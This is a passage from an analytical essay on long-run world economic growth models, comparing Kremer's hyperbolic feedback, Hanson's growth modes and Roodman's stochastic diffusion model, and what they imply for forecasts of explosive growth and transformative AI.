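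Population history alone can be used to estimate only the combination B = λ − (1 − φ)c, not λ and φ separately. A model with λ = 0 and φ = 4 also gives B = 1 when c = 1/3, even though population has no effect on technology growth in that model. Kremer rules it out with modern evidence, because it implies that technology grows eight times as fast each time it doubles, which has not happened in modern times. To find λ and φ separately, Kremer assumes that the modern economy is in a steady state in which technology grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as population. If technology grows at 2 percent a year and population at 1 percent, with B = 1 and c = 1/3, then φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2.

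That calculation uses population growth as a proxy for growth in research. The number of researchers has risen much faster than population, and measuring it directly changes the answer. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as growth divided by the effective number of researchers. For the whole US economy, they measure research effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. They also study particular industries, products and firms. They find that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

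From their US data for 1930 to 2015, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity falls by about 3.1 percent for each 1 percent improvement in technology. This 3.1 is 1 − φ, which gives the φ of −2.1 mentioned earlier. Putting it into Kremer's model with c = 1/3 gives

B = 1 − 3.1 × 1/3 = −0.03,

which is almost exactly exponential growth. The result is sensitive to both numbers, as the table shows for λ = 1.

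| φ | c = 0.1 | c = 1/3 | c = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kremer's simple model) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| −2.1 (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.69 | −0.03 | −0.55 |
| −3.0 (research measured in goods) | 0.60 | −0.33 | −1.00 |

The last row comes from Roodman, who repeated the US calculation after adjusting research spending for consumer prices instead of researchers' wages. Kremer thought one-third was a generous estimate of land's share, because sharecropping landlords usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies did work other than farming. Once the model includes capital that people can accumulate, only land's own share matters, and Kremer uses 0.1 as an illustration. Roodman's theoretical model also gives fixed resources a share of 0.1, which is why stable output is impossible in that model until φ falls to −9.

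B is positive whenever the land share, c, is smaller than λ/(1 − φ). Kremer's steady-state assumption puts that ratio at 2, so B is positive for any land share. With φ = −2.1 and λ = 1, the ratio is 0.32, and a land share of one-third is slightly too large. Allowing for duplicated effort by lowering λ would not help much. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, keeps λ separate from the parameter for ideas getting harder to find, but when growth is steady the data mainly determine the ratio of the two. A lower λ then comes with a higher φ, which leaves the ratio and the sign of B unchanged. Garfinkel likewise found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when a key parameter comes from more recent data.

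### Modern laboratories and ancient farms

A value of −0.03 for B cannot fit Kremer's whole series. Between 10,000 BCE and the 1960s, the population rose about 750-fold and its annual growth rate rose about 450-fold, from 0.0045 percent to 2 percent. With B = −0.03, the growth rate would have fallen by about a fifth. Errors in the ancient figures could not plausibly explain the difference, since growth near 2 percent a year would have taken 4 million people past a billion within three centuries. If the model's mechanism is right, either land's share was well below one-third or ideas were easier to build on in the past than they have been since 1930.

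φ probably differs between periods. Early farmers improved seeds, tools and methods while working, and nobody paid them for research, so nothing in the ancient record corresponds to the spending that Bloom and colleagues measure. Estimates of φ also vary widely within modern research. Chip density doubled about every two years, or about 20 times over four decades, while research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Productivity therefore fell about 0.2 percent for each 1 percent increase in density, which implies a φ of about 0.8. If that value applied to the whole economy in Kremer's model, with c = 1/3, B would be 0.93.

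The US estimate may also partly reflect how hard ideas are to sell. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that selling ideas, rather than discovering them, might have become harder. If good inventions are failing in the market, measured productivity grows slowly even when researchers are as inventive as before, and φ = −2.1 overstates how much harder discovery has become. This obstacle would have mattered much less in ancient farming, where most inventors used their own improvements.

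These objections weaken the case for applying modern φ to ancient growth, but they equally weaken the case for extrapolating from ancient growth to the future. If φ was high when farming began and is low now, the B that fits the past is too high for the future. The past value of c does not apply to the future either, because in Kremer's model c measures how strongly farmland limits population. In an economy where machines do the work, the scarce input might instead be energy, minerals or some task that still needs a person.

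### Later tests of the model

Records from before the demographic transition support the Malthusian half of the model, the link from income to population. In England between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, and in Sweden in the eighteenth and nineteenth, higher incomes raised births or lowered deaths. These records do not test whether more people produced more ideas.

Tests of the combined prediction have been less favourable to a B of 1. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is about half of Kremer's, though it is for output instead of population. Output and population grew together while incomes stayed at subsistence, so the same B should describe both in that period. Incomes also rose after 1800, so the two exponents may differ from then on. Garfinkel found very little support for growth proportional to size before the Industrial Revolution in several population data sets, including archaeological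 ones that Kremer did not have.

Garfinkel also thinks the model gives innovation too large a role in premodern growth. When farmers move onto empty land, or a known crop reaches a new region, the population can rise for centuries without anyone inventing anything. One of Kremer's own regressions suggests faster growth before 200 BCE than the model predicts, and Kremer mentions the settlement of new land as a possible reason.

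It is harder to tell from these data whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. Kremer finds no break at 1800 in the full weighted series, but he does find one if the series stops in 1960, before population growth slowed. He allows that research may have become more productive around 1800, or that a cluster of related inventions made each other easier. Either change would alter the constants in the equation partway through the record, so the extra growth after 1800 would come partly from a one-time shift as well as from the larger population.

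## Hanson's alternative: a few jumps between steady growth rates

Kremer's regressions left open whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. The economist Robin Hanson modelled it as a series of steps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (working paper, 1998, revised 2000). In his model, world output grows at a steady percentage rate for a very long time and then moves to a much faster steady rate. He calls each period of steady growth a growth mode and identifies three: hunting, farming and industry.

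### Adding exponentials together

In the simplest version of the model, world output is a sum of terms, each growing exponentially at its own constant rate. The growth rate of the total is the average of the terms' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. A slow-growing term that starts out large dominates until a faster-growing term, negligible at first, overtakes it and raises the total's growth rate to its own. Growth accelerates only while one term is taking over from another.

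Hanson fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output between 2 million BCE and 2000. Most came from De Long, but for the time before 10,000 BCE he substituted newer population estimates, based partly on genetic evidence. The model fitted well with four terms, with an average error of 1.8 percent. It fitted visibly worse with three, because a simple sum moves from farming to industry too abruptly. The extra term has a doubling time of 58 years, and Hanson found no natural interpretation for it beyond slowing that transition.

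He therefore tried a second version, which combines an old term X and a new term Y as

(X^a + Y^a)^(1/a).

When a = 1, this is the simple sum. Larger values of a make the transition sharper, and values near zero make it very gradual. Three terms are then enough, with an average error of 1.7 percent.

| Mode | Doubling time, four-term sum | Starts to dominate | Doubling time, three-mode version | Starts to dominate |
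|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

For the move to farming, a is 2.4. Hanson takes this to mean that farming replaced hunting, since the two competed for land and labour. For the move to industry, a is only 0.094, which suggests that farming and industry helped each other. The low value also lengthens the transition, so that industry's weight in the growth rate takes about 430 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, compared with 40 years in a simple sum of the same two terms. Industry overtakes farming only in 2020, which means that much of the twentieth century's non-farm economy has to count as "farming", a difficulty Hanson acknowledges.

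### Projecting a fourth mode

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that output doubles a similar number of times in each mode, and that the doubling time halves a similar number of times at each transition. In the three-mode version, output doubled 8.9 times during hunting and 7.6 times during farming. The doubling time halved 7.9 times when farming began and 7.2 times when industry began. As another example, he adds the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times over 550 million years, although brain size is not a measure of output.

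Each past value gives one sample forecast. The last date in each row comes from the brains.

| Version | Next mode begins | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Four-term sum | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years |
| Three modes | 1976, 1996 or 2072 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Three modes, counting a term's doublings only while it dominates | 2067, 2075 or 2120 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

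The doubling times in weeks agree closely, but the four-term sum fits the data almost as well and allows a doubling time of up to four years. The dates span two centuries, and three of them had passed before Hanson finished the revision. He wrote that a dramatic change within a century was hard to avoid if the pattern held. In the more cautious abstract of a later version, he writes that the record only "weakly suggests" such a change.

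He also checked what the model would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-term sum forecast a 35-fold increase in output over the twentieth century, and the actual increase was 37-fold. The three-mode version forecast only 22-fold because it put the transition to industry around 2060. These forecasts test how well the model extrapolates a mode that has already begun, which is easier than predicting a new one. A forecaster in the farming era, with hunting as the only precedent, would have expected farming to last 8.9 doublings instead of 7.6. At 909 years per doubling, that would have put industry about 1,200 years too late. The forecaster would have done better on industry's doubling time, predicting 3.8 years compared with the fitted 6.3.

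Growth since 2000 has fallen short of both versions. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the four-term sum implies growth by a factor of about 2.4 and the three-mode version about 2.7. The three-mode version overshoots more because it assumes growth is still accelerating toward the full industrial rate. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* repeats the expectation that growth will accelerate, until output doubles about every six years.

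### A staircase or a ramp

The same record can look like continuous acceleration because, across whole modes, growth rose roughly as the 0.9 power of output, as it would on a hyperbola with B = 0.9. In Hanson's estimates, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. Output doubled 7.6 times under farming, and the growth rate then doubled 7.2 times. Within a mode, Hanson's model has a constant growth rate, while the hyperbola has a gradually rising one. Telling the two models apart requires accurate growth rates for the long farming era, where the estimates are weakest.

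The record after 1500 is better. AI researcher Paul Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. On average, each doubling took about 55 percent as long as the one before. If output were simply the sum of a farming economy and an industrial economy, each growing at a steady rate, the doubling time would have stayed near 900 years and then fallen to about 15 within roughly a century. The gradual shortening favours continuous acceleration, but the next two doubling times in the list, 20 years and more than 20, do not.

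English records give a more detailed picture. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, inferred productivity from wages and population. By 1630 English wages and population were both almost back to their 1300 levels, which suggests that productivity had not changed. They estimate zero productivity growth before 1600, 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. That looks like a break followed by further acceleration. But their margin of error for the Middle Ages includes the very slow growth implied by Kremer's population figures, so even these unusually good records don't show whether productivity was flat or growing slowly along the early part of a hyperbola.

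The two models differ more in their forecasts than in how well they fit past data. If acceleration is continuous, growth should speed up as output rises, without any special event, and the slowdown since the 1970s is an anomaly. Under Hanson's model, growth should stay near its present rate until a new mode appears. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, predicts that within about a century the economy will switch, in under five years, to doubling every month or faster.

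Jumps can also lead to a singularity. Roodman points out that an endless series of Hanson's modes would reach infinity in finite time. If each mode lasted eight doublings and was 150 times faster than the last, the next mode would take about 18 weeks and the one after it less than a day. The whole series would end about four months after the industrial mode did.

Growth within a mode may not be exponential either. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that US productivity rises by similar absolute amounts over time, so its percentage growth rate falls. Philippon's *Additive Growth* extends this pattern further back, with the size of the increments changing in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. On this view, productivity growth has jumped before, but its percentage rate would drift toward zero without another jump.

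### Extra parameters and different kinds of economy

In 2020, Christiano and Garfinkel argued over the two readings in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Christiano objected that a model with more parameters will fit almost any data more closely. But its prior probability is spread over many more combinations of dates and rates, so even someone who first thought jumps and continuous acceleration equally likely should give any particular set of three exponentials a low probability.

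Both of Hanson's versions have eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has two or three. His best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and a singularity in 2004. Under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, Hanson's model would lose about 20 points for its additional parameters on 54 observations but gain at least 90 for its smaller errors, so it would still score better than the simple hyperbola. But this calculation treats the errors as independent, and Hanson's errors come in waves lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years. Christiano was also defending Roodman's version of the hyperbola, in which random shocks alter the later path. He expected it to fit China's population record better than a series of exponentials if both models allowed for noise, but he presented no such comparison.

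Christiano also complained that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 "terribly", the same defect that had led Hanson to add a fourth term. Garfinkel replied that a change from one kind of economy to another need not look like a sum of exponentials, especially worldwide, because industry spread unevenly between countries. He added that much of the population data for 1500 to 1800 is guesswork, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World a one-time boost in those centuries. This defence is fair, but a jump that can have any shape is compatible with almost any curve, so the record after 1500 cannot count as evidence for one.

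Garfinkel argued that forager, farming and industrial economies differ in kind. Foragers on the move can accumulate little capital, and much of their growth may have come from human evolution. Farming societies grew by clearing land, spreading crops and acquiring draft animals. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Christiano accepted the argument for farming, since food from farming can overtake food from foraging. For industry, he thought a long list of differences made a jump in growth less likely unless something caused them all to change together, because separate changes would average out into a smooth rise.

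Garfinkel answered that the changes were linked. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal then made labour-saving machines worth inventing. Christiano replied that if growth had already accelerated before this tipping point, the earlier acceleration was what he wanted to forecast. Even if Allen is right about why coal and machines arrived together, other causes may explain most of the acceleration between 1500 and 1800.

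Roodman objected to the sum of exponentials on different grounds. Taken literally, it implies that every economic revolution was under way from the start, growing unnoticed until it was large enough to measure. A term that doubles every 15 years halves about 790 times when traced back from 1903 to 10,000 BCE, which leaves far less than a grain of wheat. Roodman also found that the model lacks a theory in which growth depends on the state of the economy instead of the date.

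Hanson suggests that a faster mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The growth rate would then depend on output, as in the hyperbolic equation, but would rise in steps. This would answer Roodman's objection. However, the equations Hanson fitted contain no such thresholds, so his estimates can't be used to locate the next one.

### Does a break show up around 1700?

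A statistical test that found a sudden break at the Industrial Revolution would strengthen the case for jumps. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, dates the revolution's start to about 1700, earlier than the usual 1760. He treats estimates of world output since year 1 as a sample from a power-law distribution, in which the share of values above x falls as a power of x. Because such laws usually hold only above some minimum, he tries different minimums, fits the exponent to the values above each one, and calculates the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance). This gap is smallest when the minimum is $871 billion, the estimate for 1700.

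This calculation ignores the order of the observations, so it cannot test for a break in time. Shuffling the years would give the same $871 billion. The method comes from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), which uses it to find where the tail of a distribution begins. The procedure then requires testing whether a power law fits at all and comparing it with other distributions, but Naudé reports neither step for his date.

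A smooth hyperbola would also produce a power-law tail. On a hyperbolic path, the time left before the singularity when output reaches y is proportional to y^(−B), so the share of years with output above y also falls roughly as y^(−B). Naudé's exponent of about 1.6 corresponds to y^(−0.6), close to Roodman's B of 0.55. The match is only rough because the observations are unevenly spaced and stop before any singularity, but it means the tail is not evidence against continuous acceleration.

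The date is also less precise than it looks. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026), the series behind Naudé's figures, has values for 1600, 1700 and 1820 but none in between. Naudé separately argues that industrialization required six "hard steps", and he redraws output before 1700 to match, as a curve with an exponent of 6, whereas the published figures give an exponent of 0.6. Because he built the new series by assuming six steps, it cannot support that assumption.

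### What the jumps reading implies for AI

If the growth rate has jumped twice, it could jump again, and AI that replaces human work is an obvious possible cause. Hanson mentioned this possibility, citing forecasts that computers would match the human brain's raw computing power in the mid-2020s. Garfinkel thinks that a forecaster who was sure that growth had changed in jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50 percent, but he doesn't say by when.

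The predicted date of the next growth mode depends heavily on how long the forecaster assumes modes last. Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, uses 8.9 doublings for Hanson's hunting mode and 7.5 for his farming mode, and counts about 10 so far for industry. If modes have similar lengths, the next one is overdue. The essay instead assumes that a mode is equally likely to end at every doubling, and finds a 14 percent chance of a new mode within two doublings, or about 40 years. With a distribution that allows some modes to last extremely long, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

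The choice between counting doublings and counting years matters even more. Two jumps in about 26 doublings imply roughly a 30 percent chance of another in a century with five doublings, while two jumps in 12,000 years imply a chance of less than 2 percent. Christiano favours counting doublings because he thinks growth rates change faster when the economy grows faster, but two jumps are too few to show which method is right. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky calls Hanson's projection a reasonable best guess but concedes that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern.

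Evidence about AI can move these probabilities much further than the growth record can. Raising a probability from 14 to 50 percent takes evidence that is about six times as likely if a jump is near as if it is not. The 2022 Metaculus essay concluded that AI had provided nowhere near that much evidence, but newer AI systems can change that conclusion without any new growth data. The relevant evidence is about whether a fast-growing sector can keep its pace as it becomes large. Hanson notes that such sectors are common but almost always slow down, because the size of the rest of the economy limits them. In Christiano's example, an automated sector that doubles every year or two adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth once it makes up a tenth of the economy. Whether it can keep doubling after that depends on how well its products replace what people still supply.

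## Roodman's statistical model of 12,000 years of world output

Christiano's case against Hanson's jumps relied on a version of the hyperbola in which random shocks alter the later path of growth. Roodman developed that version in a paper dated June 2020 but not posted to arXiv until May 2026. He fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and found a B of 0.55 and a median date of 2047 for the singularity. Unlike a simple curve, the model gives a probability for every level of output at every date, so readers can check whether history has stayed within the predicted range, and growth since 2019 provides a new test.

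### Shocks that change later growth

Kremer used a least-squares regression to predict the growth rate in each interval from the population at its start, and treated the remainder as random error. That is reasonable when a shock in one period doesn't affect growth in the next, but on a hyperbolic path it does, because the shock changes the level, which determines later growth.

Suppose that B = 1 and an economy of size 1 grows by 50 percent in its first period. It is then at size 1.5, grows by 75 percent in the second period, and ends at about 2.6. If good luck adds 50 percentage points to growth in the first period, the economy reaches 2, then grows by 100 percent and ends at 4. If bad luck subtracts 50 points instead, it stays at 1, then grows by 50 percent and ends at 1.5. The shocks are equally large, but the lucky economy finishes about 1.4 above the undisturbed one, and the unlucky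 economy about 1.1 below it. Over more periods the imbalance grows, and a few very lucky histories end far above the rest.

Roodman points out that this makes least squares inconsistent. If the equation and its symmetric errors describe growth over five years, then the errors for growth over ten years are lopsided. Kremer assumes the same kind of error for every interval, although his intervals range from about a decade to hundreds of thousands of years. His method probably understates how often extreme outcomes occur.

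Roodman's remedy is to let shocks arrive at every instant and to derive the errors for longer intervals from them. Over a moment dt, output Y changes by

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

The term with s is the feedback from the hyperbolic equation. The constant δ (delta) is a steady rate of gain or loss. It is negative in all the fits, so it represents depreciation. The last term adds the shocks. In that term, dW is a random step whose variance is proportional to the time elapsed, and σ (sigma) sets the size of the shocks. Such a process is called a diffusion. Without depreciation and shocks, the equation reduces to the ordinary hyperbolic one.

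In the diffusion, Y^(−B) moves randomly around a falling trend instead of falling to zero in a straight line, and output explodes if Y^(−B) reaches zero. William Feller solved this kind of process in 1951, and financial economists later adopted it. His solution gives an exact formula for the probability of any level of output at any later date. However, B governs both the size of the shocks and the strength of the feedback, and Roodman warns that this restriction may misstate how random economic history has been.

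Roodman estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded series most probable when each observation is predicted from the one before it. To compare this method with least squares, he generated 10,000 artificial histories from his fitted equation, with B set to 0.552. He sampled each history at dates spaced like the real ones and applied both methods. The least-squares estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for maximum likelihood. They were also 0.019 too high on average, while the maximum likelihood estimates had almost no bias.

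A researcher using least squares would need about seven times as much data to get that gain in precision. But Roodman acknowledges that theory guarantees the result, since the artificial histories obey his equation. The simulation shows how much information least squares wastes if the diffusion model is correct, but it doesn't test whether real history follows that model.

### Four estimates of B

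Roodman fitted the model to four versions of his output series. Each starts in either 1 million BCE or 10,000 BCE, and the figures after 1950 are either annual or one per decade plus 2019. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are so uncertain. The last two columns show what each version implies for a world economy starting from its 2019 output of $73.6 trillion, in 1990 dollars.

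| Series begins | Figures after 1950 | Observations | B (standard error) | Median explosion date | Chance of no explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | annual | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 | 5 in 10^139 |
| 1 million BCE | one per decade | 38 | 0.629 (0.041) | 2041 | 7 in 10^44 |
| 10,000 BCE | annual | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 | 4 in 10^154 |
| 10,000 BCE | one per decade | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 | 8 in 10^70 |

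Roodman "mildly" prefers the version that starts in 10,000 BCE and uses one figure per decade. Its 95 percent range for the explosion date is 2047 plus or minus 16 years.

Roodman starts in 10,000 BCE for two reasons. First, the three earlier figures, which come from Deevey, are especially speculative. Second, language evolved 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and a single set of parameters is unlikely to describe growth both before and after that change. Roodman suggests that before language, a new way of making handaxes may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who invented it.

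In Roodman's model, feedback and depreciation balance at one level of output. An economy tends to shrink below that level and grow above it. The fit to the full series with annual figures puts the level at $77 million a year, but estimated output in 1 million BCE was only $50 million. Under this fit, humanity therefore had a 98 percent chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 simulated histories took off. Roodman considers whether our ancestors were extremely lucky or the model is wrong about the distant past, and says that the model is surely incomplete.

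Roodman uses one figure per decade because the model predicts each observation from the previous level alone, while over short periods economies also tend to return to a trend. A boom year is often followed by slower growth and a recession by faster growth, so annual figures can make it look as if higher output reduces growth. Because only the modern part of the series has annual figures, using them could pull the estimate of B down.

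That argument is plausible, but for the series from 10,000 BCE, switching from annual figures to one per decade raises B by 0.12, more than twice either standard error, and brings the predicted explosion forward by 26 years. Annual figures could also give a lower B because growth really has stopped accelerating since 1950. If so, the switch would discard evidence against the model.

The chances of no explosion are so small because output would have to fall below the level at which feedback and depreciation balance. In the preferred fit, that level is $69 million a year, roughly a millionth of output in 2019. But these chances are calculated on the assumption that the equation still applies. If there is a 10 percent chance that it no longer does and that growth stays moderate as a result, the chance of no explosion is about 10 percent, and the difference between one in 10^69 and one in 10^138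 has no practical meaning.

### What the estimate implies about ideas

B can be translated into the returns parameter φ if output feeds back into every input, including the number of people. Roodman derives an approximation, which in Jones's notation is

φ = 1 + 2B − 1/(2B).

When B is 0.5, φ is 1, so the level of technology doesn't affect its growth rate. The preferred B of 0.552 gives a φ of 1.2, with a standard error of 0.18. The record of the past 12,000 years therefore shows no clear tendency for ideas to become harder to find, though Roodman accepts that they may have done so in the past 50 years.

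Applied in reverse, the formula converts the modern US estimates of φ, −2.1 and −3.0, into a B of only 0.12 to 0.15. A positive B still implies a singularity, but at 3 percent growth it would be 230 to 280 years away. So even if every input again responded to output, a forecast for this century would depend on whether research behaves as it has since 1930 or as it seems to have over the much longer period.

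### Checks on the ancient figures

To see how much errors in the old data matter, Roodman reduced all the figures in proportion to their uncertainty, which divided the oldest by about 2.7 and left the newest almost unchanged. B fell to 0.492 and the median explosion date moved to 2050. When he raised the figures by the same factors, B rose to 0.616 and the date moved to 2043.

Roodman also tried De Long's output series, which ends in 2000. De Long inferred ancient incomes from a relationship between income and population growth that held from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War. He then added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman doubts that the relationship held when most people lived near subsistence, and notes that goods improved before 1800 too. Compared with Roodman's own series cut off in 2000,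 De Long's lowered B from 0.595 to 0.517 and moved the projected explosion from 2031 to 2022.

B is therefore above zero whichever figures Roodman uses. But rescaling moves all the ancient estimates in the same direction, so it mostly preserves the pattern of growth within the farming era, which Garfinkel disputes. That pattern also depends on how Roodman fills gaps in the data. He assumes that income per person rose and fell with population between the dates for which Maddison estimated income. His series therefore shows world income per person falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe.

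### Where the model fails

Actual output since 10,000 BCE stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This fit is limited evidence for the model, because Roodman chose the parameters to make the actual history probable, and the simulated histories vary widely. Of the 20 he plots, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not exploded by 5000 CE.

A stricter test compares each observation with the model's prediction from the previous one. If the model is correct, each observation should be equally likely to fall at any percentile of its predicted distribution, and a high result should not make the next one more likely to be high. The two fits with annual figures fail on both counts. The fits with one figure per decade pass the test for an even spread, perhaps only because they have so few observations, but fail the test for independence. In the preferred fit,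 errors this strongly related would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

The related errors come from two periods. In one check, Roodman fitted the model only to the data up to 1700 and simulated growth to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. After he added the 1820 figure and refitted the model, output in 1870 was again above the 90th percentile, and so was output in 1913. If the model were correct, any three given observations in a row would all be above the 90th percentile only once in a thousand times. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which gives some support to Hanson's view that growth jumps, although Roodman's own model has no jumps.

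The model's errors since 1960 are in the opposite direction. In the preferred fit, each observation from 1960 onward falls at a lower percentile of its predicted range than the one before. The model predicts that growth will keep accelerating as output rises, which hasn't happened.

This has moved the predicted explosion date later. With data up to 2000, Roodman's method puts the median at 2031, 31 years away. With data up to 2019, the median is 2047, 28 years away, so the predicted singularity came only three years closer in nineteen years. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the same pattern over several decades and compares it to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away.

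The model fits worst for income per person. B is 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France, which stands in for the most productive economies. Starting from the incomes of 10,000 BCE, the median simulated history explodes in about 6800 BCE for the world and 6700 BCE for France. Actual incomes were nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose steeply within a few centuries. Only a very strong feedback can reproduce such a sudden rise, but it usually makes the rise start much too early. Roodman expected a poor fit, because an economy reinvests its total output, and income per person also depends on population.

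The model fits population better than output. For population, B is 0.558, almost the same as for output and about half of Kremer's 1.03, so most of the gap between Roodman's output estimate and Kremer's population estimate comes from the method, not from the switch to output. The fitted equation implies population growth of 1.2 percent in 2019, close to the actual 1.1 percent. Yet its median explosion date is 2175, while the United Nations expects population to peak in the 2080s. The equation can match the current population and growth rate and still be wrong about the direction of change, because it contains no information about falling birth rates.

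### Growth since 2019

Ignoring shocks and depreciation, the years left before a singularity equal 1/(B × g), where g is the current growth rate of output. The output forecast puts the singularity in 2047, 28 years after 2019. With a B of 0.55, output would have had to grow by 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 percent, in 2019. World output actually grew by about 3 percent that year, less than half as fast.

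The discrepancy arises because the model calculates growth from the level of output alone. Output in 2019 was about fourteen times its 1950 level, so the fitted growth rate is far above the rates of the past seventy years.

The next table compares growth on a smooth path to 2047 with the actual record. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026). Those for 2025 and 2026 come from the IMF's October outlook, as reported by Geng and Liu (2026) in *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*. The 2026 figure is a forecast.

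| World growth, percent | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to a singularity in 2047 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| Recorded | −2.7 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

On the smooth path, output in 2026 would be 68 percent higher than in 2019. It is actually about 23 percent higher, an average of 3 percent a year. The pandemic explains only part of the shortfall, because growth has averaged only 3.4 percent since 2022. War in the Middle East has also slowed growth this year. According to Geng and Liu, the Fund estimates that disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz could lower growth by 0.9 percentage points. Adding back the full 0.9 points would raise growth in 2026 to 4 percent, less than half the rate on the smooth path.

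Seven years of data are too few to reject the model on their own. Under the model, with Roodman's fitted shocks included, the chance of output being as low as it is in 2026 was roughly one in six. The evidence against the model is stronger when combined with its earlier errors, since growth has now been lower than the model predicts for more than half a century.

Starting from actual growth changes the forecast considerably. The following dates keep B at 0.552 and again ignore shocks and depreciation.

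| Growth in 2019 | Growth reaches 30 percent | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 percent (implied by the fit) | 2041 | 2047 |
| 3 percent (world record) | 2073 | 2079 |
| 2 percent (roughly the richest countries) | 2104 | 2110 |

The lowest growth rate matters because part of world growth comes from poorer countries catching up, which cannot continue forever. The United States grew by 2.1 percent in 2025, according to the IMF. The dates shift so much because the early stages of a hyperbola take the longest. Growth takes as many years to rise from 3.25 to 6.5 percent as from 6.5 percent to infinity, and on the fitted curve, that slow first stage is already over.

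The later dates may not be better forecasts. They are too late if recent decades have been unusually slow and growth returns to the long-run curve. They also depend on the assumption that growth will accelerate, which the recent record gives little reason to expect.

### Instability instead of infinity

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He presents the model as an outside view, a forecast based on how often something has happened before rather than on the details of the present case. The inside view is that world growth will slow to 2.5 percent a year or less as population levels off and poor countries catch up. He thinks the conflict between the two views should make forecasters less sure of steady growth, but he does not think the outside view should replace the inside view.

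An outside view is usually most informative when there are many similar cases, as when a builder estimates the delay on a new house from the delays on fifty earlier ones. The world economy has only one history, and each of the 35 observations in the preferred series depends on the one before. The series gives some idea of how growth has changed, but it includes no economy that has already reached the next stage.

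Roodman concludes from the infinities that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests. He illustrates this with a simulated economy in which output feeds back into four inputs: technology, capital, population and skills. When population starts at 1 and the other three inputs at 0.03117, the economy nearly stagnates for a long period, then explodes around the year 1800. When the other three start at 0.03107, only 0.3 percent lower, the economy never takes off and declines instead.

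Instability can also lead to collapse. In another simulation, Roodman adds natural resources, which renew by 0.1 percent a year but shrink as production uses them up. At first the slow growth in resources helps the economy, and the explosion begins about a thousand years earlier. The same feedback that produced this acceleration then raises production so fast that the resources run out, and output falls to zero.

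This simulation shows that a model can match the historical acceleration without predicting infinite output, so the fact that output can't be infinite is a poor reason to reject every model with such feedback. The simulation is much weaker as a forecast of collapse, because its economy keeps depleting resources at a fixed rate however scarce they become, whereas real people would respond to rising prices by using less or finding substitutes. Roodman acknowledges this and hopes the scenario is unrealistic. The fixed rates are also a weakness of his explosive simulations, since people might save or invest differently as growth accelerated.

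### Using the model to date transformative AI

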